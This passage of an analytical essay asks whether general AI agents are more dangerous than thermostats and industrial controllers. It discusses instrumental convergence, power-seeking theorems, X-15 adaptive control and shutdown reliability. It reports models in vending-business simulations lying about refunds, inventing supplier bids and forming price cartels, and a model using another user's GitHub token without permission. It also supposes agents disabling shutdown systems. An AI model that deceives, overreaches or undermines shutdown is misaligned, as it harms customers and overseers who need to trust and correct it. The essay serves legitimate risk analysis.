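| 1 unit | 95% | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.0 |
| 10 units | 99% | 99.0 | 98.0 | 89.0 |
| 100 units | 99.9% | 99.9 | 89.9 | −0.1 |

If there is no penalty for using resources, the system takes all hundred units and would take more if they helped. With a penalty of 0.1 points per unit, it stops at ten. With a penalty of 1 point per unit, it takes none and uses the heater it already has.

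Going from ten units to a hundred adds 0.9 percentage points for 90 more units, so it is worthwhile only if what the system gives up for each unit is worth less than 0.01 points. If a thousand units would raise the chance to 99.99%, that step would be worthwhile only if the sacrifice per unit were below 0.0001 points. On this pattern, the sacrifice per unit has to fall a hundredfold to justify each tenfold expansion. Any fixed sacrifice per unit eventually stops the system, but Bostrom expects it to keep falling for a very advanced agent. In his example, a single probe that can copy itself would be enough to start collecting resources across much of the universe.

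The system will limit its electricity use only if using more lowers its own score. If it takes electricity from the neighbours and its objective does not mention them, its score does not fall however much they suffer. The penalty must also be large enough relative to the reward. If the designers had made success worth 10,000 points and left the penalty at 0.1, the system would go up to a hundred units again.

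Taking resources can also make failure more likely. Suppose that seizing a hundred units carries a 2% chance that people notice and shut the system down before morning. The system's chance of success is then 0.98 × 99.9%, or about 97.9%, which is lower than the 99% it would have with ten units. This gives a weak system a reason for restraint, but the reason fades if the system becomes good enough at avoiding discovery or resisting people.

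A thermostat doesn't make this calculation, because it has no estimate of the chance that its sensor is wrong and no way to get a second one. The miscalibrated sensor left a room at 17 °C because the thermostat could not allow for the possibility that its reading was wrong. A system that could do so would avoid that fault, but if it also had many means, it could have a reason to keep checking endlessly.

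Designers can limit the problem by how they write the goal. A deadline helps because checking after eight o'clock can't change whether the room was warm in time. They could also tell the system to accept the first plan with at least a 95% chance of success. That would let it stop at one unit, but it could still choose the plan with the power supply if it considered that plan first. *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's later book, includes among its research topics how to ask for ten paperclips without also asking for unlimited effort to make success slightly more likely.

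### Thorstad's replies

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that we can infer from this what agents will do. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

He separates three claims that writers often treat as one. The first is that certain means would make many goals easier to reach. The second is that many intelligent agents would likely pursue those means. The third is that they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but most of the evidence supports the first.

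Thorstad's bank robbery example works like the cost column in the table. An agent that gives enough weight to the neighbours will leave their electricity alone, even though taking it would raise its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points. This doesn't contradict Bostrom's conclusion about limited goals, which assumes the agent faces no relevant cost. Thorstad and Bostrom disagree about whether real AI systems will give enough weight to the harm they do to other people.

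A common reason for pessimism is that training gives AI systems goals that differ from what people want. Thorstad grants that this will happen to some degree, but he thinks the degree matters. A system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much has a wrong goal but isn't dangerous. A catastrophe would require a system that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or one whose other goals easily outweigh it.

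Thorstad also argues that examples of badly learned goals come mostly from very simple systems. In one, a program rewarded for opening chests learned to collect keys for their own sake. Language models, by contrast, understand instructions in context. He asked GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave moral reasons.

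A model's answers to direct questions are weak evidence of how it will act. A model that correctly answers a question about a monstrous plan may still act badly in the middle of a long task, where the wrong step is small and helps get it done.

Some researchers have tried to support instrumental convergence with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain class of models, an agent does best by keeping its options open, and therefore staying switched on, under most ways of assigning rewards to states. In a simplified version, an agent can end up in one of ten states, one of which is permanent shutdown. If we assign ten different values to these states at random, shutdown has the highest value one time in ten, so the agent does better by avoiding it the other nine times.

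Thorstad answers by imagining that the shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent might count sheep there, and it can move freely within the network but never leave. If Dreamland has 91 states and there are nine states elsewhere, the best state lies in Dreamland in 91% of shuffles. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would go there. Either engineers have an easy remedy for dangerous agents, or an intelligent agent would treat all 91 states as much the same. In the second case, we can't learn what agents will value by counting states.

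He adds that a shuffle is not a realistic account of where values come from. A man might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers is mathematically possible, and adding blackmail and murder to his options makes many more bad shuffles possible, but those extra options hardly make him more likely to commit a crime.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises further objections. One, which he calls the wise fool problem, is that the theorems concern agents clever enough to defeat humanity but represent them with simple models of learning by reward, which leave little room for moral reasons. Another is that the theorems assume almost nothing about AI designers, who will use their judgment.

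The objections are strong against the theorems as forecasts about trained systems, but weaker against Bostrom's argument about certainty. That argument depends only on whether a particular system's doubts and the drawbacks of continuing would lead it to stop, not on a count of possible goals. And the fact that a system may come to understand and care about morality doesn't show that it will. Thorstad acknowledges that the system's motivation is open to argument, but places the burden of proof on those who predict disaster.

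*Instrumental Convergence?*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, supports a weaker form of convergence. Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are random and asks which choices would still tend to be rational. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards preserving present desires. The first bias resembles the reason for endless checking. But according to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that taking power from people might not keep an agent's options open, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

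### General agents in narrow jobs

Developers now routinely give one general system many different narrow jobs, including physical control. Thornley cites work on AI-guided robots that can interpret and carry out multi-step instructions in ordinary language. A robot with such broad abilities could still be unreliable. For example, if it succeeded at six tasks in ten, and the outcomes were independent, it would complete five tasks in a row only about 8% of the time.

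Running a shop is a better test of what a general agent does with its extra means. The AI safety company Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending-machine business. According to The Decoder, in the original 2025 version the agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. Each run took about 2,000 interactions and five to ten hours. In some runs the agent beat human performance, while in others it broke down and turned to conspiracy theories.

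Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, which lasts a simulated year and averages each model's score over five runs. The agent's aim is to have as much money as possible. It manages stock, prices and orders, and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. Andon Labs also runs real machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

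In the simulation, newer models earned much more. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, an article on that model's release, reports a result of $8,017.59, compared with the previous record of $5,478.16, set by Gemini 3 Pro. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports an average final balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5.

Both models deceived people in the simulation. Opus 4.6 told a customer that it had processed a refund when it had not, and misled suppliers about what it had bought before. Opus 5 made up bids from suppliers.

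In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. Futurism reports that Claude organised a price cartel there, raised bottled water to $3 and congratulated itself on its "pricing coordination". It sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. When rivals ran short, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found similar conduct in Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote, and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The plan is close to what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, since controlling a rival helps make money. In other Andon Labs business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

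Other capable models behaved differently in the same setting. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception or power-seeking that earlier Claude models had shown, although Opus 4.8 still joined some cartels. The model also earned much less than the previous Opus and Sonnet models.

But honesty did not always cost money. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman has an interest in the comparison, but Andon Labs' results partly support him. GPT-5.5 also beat Opus 4.8, and when it competed with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, only Fable 5 started price collusion.

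An ordinary vending machine has a thermostat for its drinks and perhaps a rule for reordering stock, but it cannot lie to a supplier because it has no way to write to one. General competence made the deception possible, but models given the same task behaved differently, so competence and a profit goal did not make it inevitable. Differences in training are a likely explanation. The variation fits Thorstad's distinction between what would help an agent and what the agent will do. But the results count against his hope that moral understanding will restrain models, since any of these models could explain why it is wrong to lie about a refund.

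The shop does not fully isolate the effect of competence, because the instruction to make as much money as possible is open-ended. A version in which the model had to finish the year with $5,000 would show how much of the misconduct depends on the open-ended goal. Human buyers invent rival quotes too. Because the customers and suppliers are simulated, a model may also treat the exercise as a game in which bluffing is allowed.

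A coding test of Opus 4.6 had a much narrower goal. According to the article on the model's release, researchers asked it to open a pull request, a proposal to change a program's code, on the website GitHub, but it lacked the necessary credentials. Instead of asking for access, it found another user's access token and used it without permission. The task had a definite end and involved no profit, rivals or long-term plan. A fixed script with the same task would have stopped with an error when GitHub rejected its request. The model had another way to finish the job because it could search for a credential and recognise what one was for. A single incident does not show how often this happens, but it shows that a general agent can overstep its permission even when its goal is small and finite.

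## Planning, learning, authority and speed as other explanations

A general AI agent differs from a thermostat in planning, learning, authority and speed as well as in general competence, so comparing the two cannot show which difference matters. If each of these five features can be present or absent, there are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations, and the two systems cover only two.

Engineers have built devices with some of the other combinations. If machines that plan have a good safety record, planning alone is not enough to make a machine with a goal dangerous, although it may be in combination with something else.

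### Planning in refineries

A PID controller responds to present and past errors, with at most a straight-line forecast. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the process to plan over a moving window of time. The controller measures the process and predicts what different sequences of actions would do over the window. It picks the sequence with the lowest predicted penalty among those that violate no constraint, carries out only the first step, then measures and plans again.

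In this example, the room from the earlier examples starts at 20 °C, the outside air is at 0 °C, and the heater gives at most 3,000 watts. Each 1,000 watts beyond the heat losses warms the room by one degree in an hour. The forecast for the second and third hours is −15 °C. The controller compares three plans that differ in the first hour and then run the heater at full power. Each plan's penalty is the sum of (T − 20)² at the end of each hour, where T is the room temperature in °C. To keep the arithmetic simple, the losses in each hour depend on the temperature at the start of that hour.

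| Heat in the first hour | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 watts | 20.0 °C | 19.5 °C | 19.05 °C | 1.15 |
| 2,500 watts | 20.5 °C | 19.95 °C | 19.46 °C | 0.55 |
| 3,000 watts | 21.0 °C | 20.4 °C | 19.86 °C | 1.18 |

The controller chooses 2,500 watts and warms the room before the cold front arrives. An ordinary thermostat would not do this, because at 20 °C it has no error to correct. An hour later the controller measures the room temperature again and, if the front is late, replaces the rest of the plan.

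The American engineer Charles Cutler developed an early version of model predictive control at Shell, where it became the standard way to control complex processes in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Refineries and chemical plants still use it, usually in addition to basic PID controllers. It sends setpoints to these controllers, which can keep running without it.

Machines that plan have worked in hazardous plants for decades, but their safety record is not well measured, since nobody counts their operating hours as airlines count flights. Their design is better evidence about the risk that they escape human control. A refinery controller's model contains temperatures, pressures and flows, but has no variable for the operator who might switch the controller off. Like MuZero, the controller cannot plan to prevent her from doing so, however far ahead it plans.

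A planner could consider such a plan only if its model included people, which requires the cross-domain planning that Arbital describes. That ability is part of general competence, so planning is only partly a separate explanation from generality.

### The adaptive controller on the X-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew so high that its control surfaces had almost no effect, then returned to thick air, where they worked strongly. A gain that suited one altitude was wrong for another, so the third X-15 carried the MH-96, a controller that adjusted its own gain in flight.

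NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the controller compared the aircraft's rate of rotation with that of an ideal aircraft after the same stick movement. The controller raised its gain until the system began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then kept adjusting the gain to hold the oscillation below a preset size. Designers did not need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately, and the aircraft responded to the pilot in nearly the same way in almost all flight conditions.

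This is learning in a minimal sense, since the controller adjusted only a gain for each axis of rotation. But even this can make the aircraft unstable if the gain adjusts too slowly. In the earlier example of a controller that corrects a room's temperature once a minute, the swings grow if each correction is more than twice the error. Suppose that in thin air one unit of control movement has an effect of 0.1, and the controller has raised its gain to 15. Each correction is then 1.5 times the error, and the swings fade. If the aircraft descends and the effect doubles to 0.2 before the gain comes down, each correction is three times the error, and the swings grow.

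On 15 November 1967, the third X-15 crashed and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, electrical arcing from an experiment's motor began to disturb the aircraft's systems and continued for nearly three minutes. The nose drifted right while ground control assured Adams that his heading was good. At 10:33:05 he took direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in near-vacuum, but apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96.

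| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 begins to swing the control surfaces between their limits, at up to 26 degrees per second |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation put destructive loads on the structure, and that disengaging the controller would probably have prevented it. They also think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. An earlier NASA account also attributes the break-up to the MH-96. Yet the accident board's two major recommendations were adding a heading display in the control room and testing pilots for susceptibility to vertigo, neither of which would have changed the controller.

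*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident up to then to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. NASA reported in 1971 that the system had been highly reliable over 65 flights. Those flights include the fatal one, and the report was referring largely to electronic faults, which backup components usually hid from the pilot.

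One fatal crash in 65 MH-96 flights is a rate of 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04% to 8%. If the programme's one fatal crash had been equally likely on any of the three X-15s' 199 flights, the chance of it happening on an MH-96 flight would have been about one in three. The crash rate is therefore weak evidence against adaptive control. The system's known tendency to oscillate when its gain was near the maximum is stronger evidence.

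The MH-96 changed its gain, which is how strongly it acted, but did not learn a new goal. It failed by oscillating, as fixed controllers can when their gain is too high. Learning made the failure harder to foresee because the gain depended on what had happened earlier in the flight.

### Learned cooling

Google's data centres have used a system that learns far more than a gain. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a program that recommended ways to save energy on cooling, which operators carried out by hand. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe its successor, which controlled the equipment directly.

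Every five minutes, the successor took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different actions would affect future energy use and temperature, and the system chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfied its safety constraints. At launch it used about 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline. After nine months and tens of millions more training examples, the saving was about 30%.

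The system also surprised its operators by using winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. It did this only with equipment that the operators had already put under its control.

Comparing a controller with past performance can confuse its effect with changes in weather or equipment. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran a better test with the building-management company Trane, alternating daily between a learned controller and Trane's usual rules. They tested it on a university campus and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% at the other.

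At each step, that controller sampled 100,000 permitted actions and predicted the energy use of each, along with 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits. It discarded an action if

predicted value + α × uncertainty > limit

where α sets how cautious the controller is. Suppose that α is 1 and the water must not exceed 10 °C. An action with a predicted temperature of 9.5 °C and an uncertainty of 0.3 degrees passes, because the sum is 9.8. With an uncertainty of 0.8 degrees the sum is 10.3, so the controller discards the action, even though it expects the same temperature.

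From the remaining actions, the controller usually chose one with low predicted energy use, but sometimes it chose one whose effect was uncertain, to gather information. It retrained every day on all the data collected so far, so it was learning by experimenting on buildings that people were using.

These controllers plan and learn, and their objective is close to open-ended because using less energy always scores better. Without constraints, they would score best by turning off the cooling, but they worked safely within narrow limits.

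*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence from the two buildings as field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning unless a public primary source establishes that they used it, though Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe their algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. Whether or not it used reinforcement learning, the data-centre system learned from operating data and controlled real equipment, so it is evidence about learning. But a few months of reported use and two experiments cannot rule out rare failures.

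### Limits on action and independent shutdown

The cooling systems had little authority. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, including two separate checks on every action, automatic fallback to a neutral state and a human override. Google also confined the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

A limit on actions is easier to guarantee than a limit on outcomes. A program can reject any command outside a permitted range, but whether the water then stays below 10 °C depends on the weather, the building and the accuracy of the predictions. Luo and colleagues could guarantee that their controller's actions would stay within limits, but found it impossible to guarantee the same for future measurements. Similarly, the owner of an AI agent that sends email can cap the number of messages it sends, but can't control what people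 do after reading them.

Designers can restore authority that they have limited, as they did on the X-15. The MH-96's actuators could move the control surfaces only part of the way from their resting position. According to NASA, the designers added a second loop that shifted the resting position, giving the system the surfaces' full travel.

Many hazardous plants also have a separate system that shuts the process down if the main controller fails. A tank may have one sensor and valve to control its level, and another sensor and valve that stop the flow if the level gets too high. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 sets reliability targets for such safety functions at four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that has to act no more than once a year, the target limits the average probability that it fails when needed. For one that acts more often or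 continuously, the target limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> |

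A rate of 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour is one dangerous failure in about 11,400 years of continuous operation.

Suppose that the tank's main controller lets the level rise too high once in 20 years, and that the shutdown system fails 5 times in 1,000, which is within SIL 2. The tank then overflows at a rate of

0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025 per year

or once in 4,000 years. A company with 1,000 such tanks would still expect an overflow every four years.

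The shutdown system is more reliable when engineers test it more often, because a broken valve can go unnoticed until someone needs it. If the system breaks at a small rate λ per year and engineers test it every T years, a fault has existed for half the interval, on average, when a test finds it. The probability of failure when needed is roughly λT/2. With λ = 0.01 and a yearly test, this is 0.005. With a test every four years, it is 0.02, which is only SIL 1.

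A second shutdown device helps if it fails independently of the first. If each fails 5 times in 1,000, the probability that both fail is then 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025. But if one failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, the probability is at least 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025, ten times as high. At the Amoco refinery, for example, the same chemical plugged both the pressure sensor's opening and the relief valve.

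These figures also assume that the controller is not working against the shutdown system. An ordinary controller cannot do this, but a general agent might. If the agent disabled the system one time in five before it was needed, the probability of failure would be at least 0.2, however reliable the hardware.

Authority is very likely part of the explanation, because a device that cannot affect the world cannot harm it. But general competence can increase authority. With the same internet connection, a program that can persuade people, write software and hire workers can affect the world far more than one that can only download weather forecasts.

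### What a stability proof guarantees

Controllers may also be safer than AI agents because engineers can prove how they will behave. In the once-a-minute example, let m be the correction as a multiple of the error. After each correction the new error is (1 − m) times the old one, so

new squared error = (1 − m)² × old squared error

When m is between 0 and 2, the multiplier (1 − m)² is below 1, so the squared error shrinks every minute from any starting temperature and the room approaches its setpoint. Engineers call a quantity that must keep shrinking like this a Lyapunov function. Finding one proves stability for infinitely many starting points without testing each one.

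The proof can hold even when the designers don't know the process exactly. Suppose they choose a gain that should make m equal to 1, but the heater's real effect could be anywhere from half to one and a half times what they expect. Then m lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the proof still holds. It fails if the effect is 2.5 times what they expect. The proof also requires up-to-date readings, since a one-minute delay lowers the limit on m from 2 to 1.

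Limits on the actuator can invalidate a proof as well. Suppose that an error doubles every second if nothing corrects it, and that the controller can remove at most 1 unit per second. An error of 0.8 grows to 1.6, the controller removes 1, and 0.6 remains. The error falls to 0.2 a second later and to zero the second after that. But an error of 1.2 grows to 2.4, the controller removes 1, and 1.4 remains. Over the next two seconds the error rises to 1.8 and then 2.6. A proof that ignored the limit would imply recovery from both errors, but the controller can recover only from errors below 1.

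Adaptive controllers are harder to analyse because the gain changes along with the error. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) warns that one earlier method for handling actuator limits had no stability proof for adaptive systems and could make some of them unstable. It proposes a controller whose stability guarantee accounts for a hard limit on how fast the command can change. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* returns to the 1967 crash and describes an adaptive controller that is designed using a Lyapunov function and allows for the limited travel of the control surfaces.

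The caption to Edwards Air Force Base's photo *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that blamed an X-15 crash on a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". A controller is robust if it still works when the real system differs from the assumptions in its design. A stable controller can therefore destroy an aircraft if the flight violates those assumptions.

Even a sound stability proof covers only the relation between the measurement and the setpoint. It does not show that the sensor is accurate or that the setpoint is what people want. The thermostat that left its room at 17 °C because of a faulty sensor could have had such a proof.

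A control system can have a good safety record without a formal proof. Engineers tune many PID loops using rules of thumb and trial and error, without proving how the actual plant will behave. These loops are still predictable in one respect, because everyone involved knows which valve each one can move.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) separates these two kinds of predictability. A strong chess program makes moves that its programmers cannot predict, but it only plays chess. Aguirre argues that general-purpose AI can be unpredictable in its range of tasks, its kinds of behaviour and its results. The learned cooling system is like the chess program, since its use of winter weather surprised people but was still a way of cooling a building.

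*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, calls for something like IEC 61508 for autonomous AI. It argues that a guarantee should include the probability of an event and a reason to believe that number. It proposes proving simple properties, such as that a person can shut the system down, but acknowledges that this is currently possible only for quite short programs. A proof about an off switch would also need assumptions about what the system can do to the switch and to the people who might use it.

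### Wiener on speed

Norbert Wiener helped define purpose in terms of feedback in 1943, but he did not conclude that purposeful machines were safe. In the 1960 paper that describes the bottle factory, he argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations and become both effective and dangerous.

Wiener also argued that assumptions about older machines could not simply be carried over to newer ones. In the nineteenth century, the novelist Samuel Butler had warned that machines might take control of humanity, and many people dismissed the idea. Wiener replied that the machines of Butler's time involved only power, whereas newer ones also did some thinking and communicating.

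Wiener's main example was a program that played draughts (checkers). A simple program gives fixed weights to features such as the number of pieces and their mobility. A learning program reviews past games and adjusts the weights to favour those that led to wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could clearly beat their programmers. Wiener inferred that the programs had partly escaped their makers' control, although they could still use only the features they had been given.

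The danger Wiener described comes from the difference in speed between machines and people. We may be able to understand everything a machine does, but only long after it has done it. Wiener treated human oversight as a feedback loop, in which people observe the machine, compare its behaviour with what they want and correct it. This loop needs information as well as an actuator, so an off switch is of little use to someone who does not know when to press it. He compared an operator who lacks that information to a patient whose muscles work but who cannot stand, because no signals tell him the position of his limbs.

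Suppose an operator needs two minutes to notice a problem and stop the system. In that time, a cooling controller that acts every five minutes can take at most one more action, while a program that acts 100 times a second takes 12,000. If each action does little harm and people can undo it, even 12,000 may not matter. But Wiener was particularly concerned with actions that are fast and irrevocable, and argued that people had better be sure in such cases that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

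Many fast controllers have good records. Electronic stability control brakes a wheel before most drivers could respond, and flight envelope protection can prevent a stall without waiting for the pilot. Engineers worked out in advance what these devices should do, and each has only a few possible actions. The bottle factory, by contrast, takes six months to ruin its owner. That is slow for a machine, but it still happens before the owner understands what is going on.

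Speed is therefore dangerous because it weakens human correction. It matters less if engineers have anticipated the machine's behaviour or an automatic shutdown can act as fast as the machine, and more if the machine learns strategies that nobody anticipated. This is why Wiener warned about learning machines and not about fast machines in general. The MH-96 fits his description better than a thermostat does, because it adjusted itself during the flight and only 17 seconds passed between the start of its final oscillation and the break-up.

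Wiener's paper is an argument and has no accident statistics. It matters here because Wiener, who helped found the cybernetic idea of purpose, accepted that simple machines have purposes and still expected danger from machines that learn. He saw the presence of a goal as neither worrying in itself nor reassuring.

### Two lists of what is dangerous together

Two recent works propose combinations of features that make AI dangerous. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, name three:

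- **Intelligence**, which covers knowledge, learning and reasoning.
- **Goal-directedness**, or a preference for some outcomes over others.
- **Affordances**, the actions available to a system and so its capacity to change the world.

They claim that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and affordances to pose the loss-of-control dangers they describe, and that removing any one would prevent most kinds of that risk. All three come in degrees. Affordances, in their sense, are close to what engineers call authority. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may have great intelligence and clear goals but has no affordances.

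Aguirre's list consists of autonomy (acting with little outside input or oversight), generality (the range of tasks a system can do) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks systems with only one of these features are the least problematic, those with two have wider uses but take major effort to manage, and those high in all three pose the greatest risk.

A thermostat has a preference for 20 °C, so it is goal-directed under Bengio and colleagues' definition, but it has very small affordances and almost no intelligence. On Aguirre's list it scores high on autonomy, since it can run for years without instructions, but close to zero on generality and intelligence. It resembles his example of an auction-bidding bot, which acts by itself but is neither general nor very capable. Both lists predict that a thermostat is safe, so its safety cannot help us choose between them.

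The lists differ most clearly on goals. Bengio and colleagues make goal-directedness one of their three requirements, and they propose to avoid the danger with a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probabilities of answers but pursues no goals. Aguirre agrees that AI systems can have goals, including some that nobody gave them, but he discusses goals separately from his three features. A system with no goals of its own could still score high on all three features if it carried out people's instructions without supervision.

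Another difference is that Aguirre treats generality as a separate item, while Bengio and colleagues regard narrow competence as a form of limited intelligence. A system that is brilliant at running an electricity grid and has full control of it, but understands nothing else, lacks generality and so falls outside Aguirre's area of greatest risk. Bengio and colleagues think that such narrow agents might be safe if their capabilities are limited enough, but they would also want to restrict this system's affordances, which would be large. They also warn that several narrow AI systems might collude.

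In a third kind of case, an AI system has low autonomy but its affordances may still be considerable. Suppose a highly capable system with its own goal can only give advice, and a person approves every step. Bengio and colleagues point out that even an AI system confined to an isolated computer can affect the world through its human operators. If the system is persuasive enough, the person's approval may provide little protection.

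Bengio and colleagues want researchers to develop AI without goals, and Aguirre wants governments to prevent anyone from developing AI that combines all three of his features. Their lists are useful for organising the risk, but neither comes from a record of accidents. The claim that all three features are necessary is based on reasoning about how people would lose control.

Neither list includes the breadth of a system's goal. Bengio and colleagues accept instrumental convergence, so on their view a narrow goal offers little protection if the other features are present. This supports the original conclusion's claim about general competence more than its claim about broad goals.

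Isolating the effect of general competence would require two systems that were otherwise alike. The closest pair in the table below is the learned cooling controller and the general AI agent that runs a small shop. Both plan and have narrow jobs, but the shop agent can also write to people, so the two differ in authority as well as competence.

| System | Plans? | Learns in use? | Authority | Can act before people intervene? | General competence? | Track record |
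|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | One heater | Seldom | No | Long, from everyday use |
| Electronic stability control | No | No | One car's brakes and engine | Yes | No | Long, with measured reductions in crashes |
| Model predictive control in a refinery | Yes | Usually not | Setpoints in one plant | Sometimes | No | Decades of use, but no good accident rate |
| Chess program | Yes | Usually not | Moves on a board | Yes | No | Decades |
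| MH-96 on the X-15 | No | Yes, its gains | One aircraft's controls | Yes | No | 65 flights, one of them fatal |
| Learned cooling controller | Yes | Yes | Cooling equipment at one site | Seldom | No | Short: months of reported use and two field experiments |
| General AI agent running a small shop | Yes | Within a task | Prices, orders and messages | Sometimes | Yes | Short, with deception in simulations |
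| General AI agent more capable than people, with wide authority | Yes | Probably | Many systems and organisations | Yes | Yes | None |
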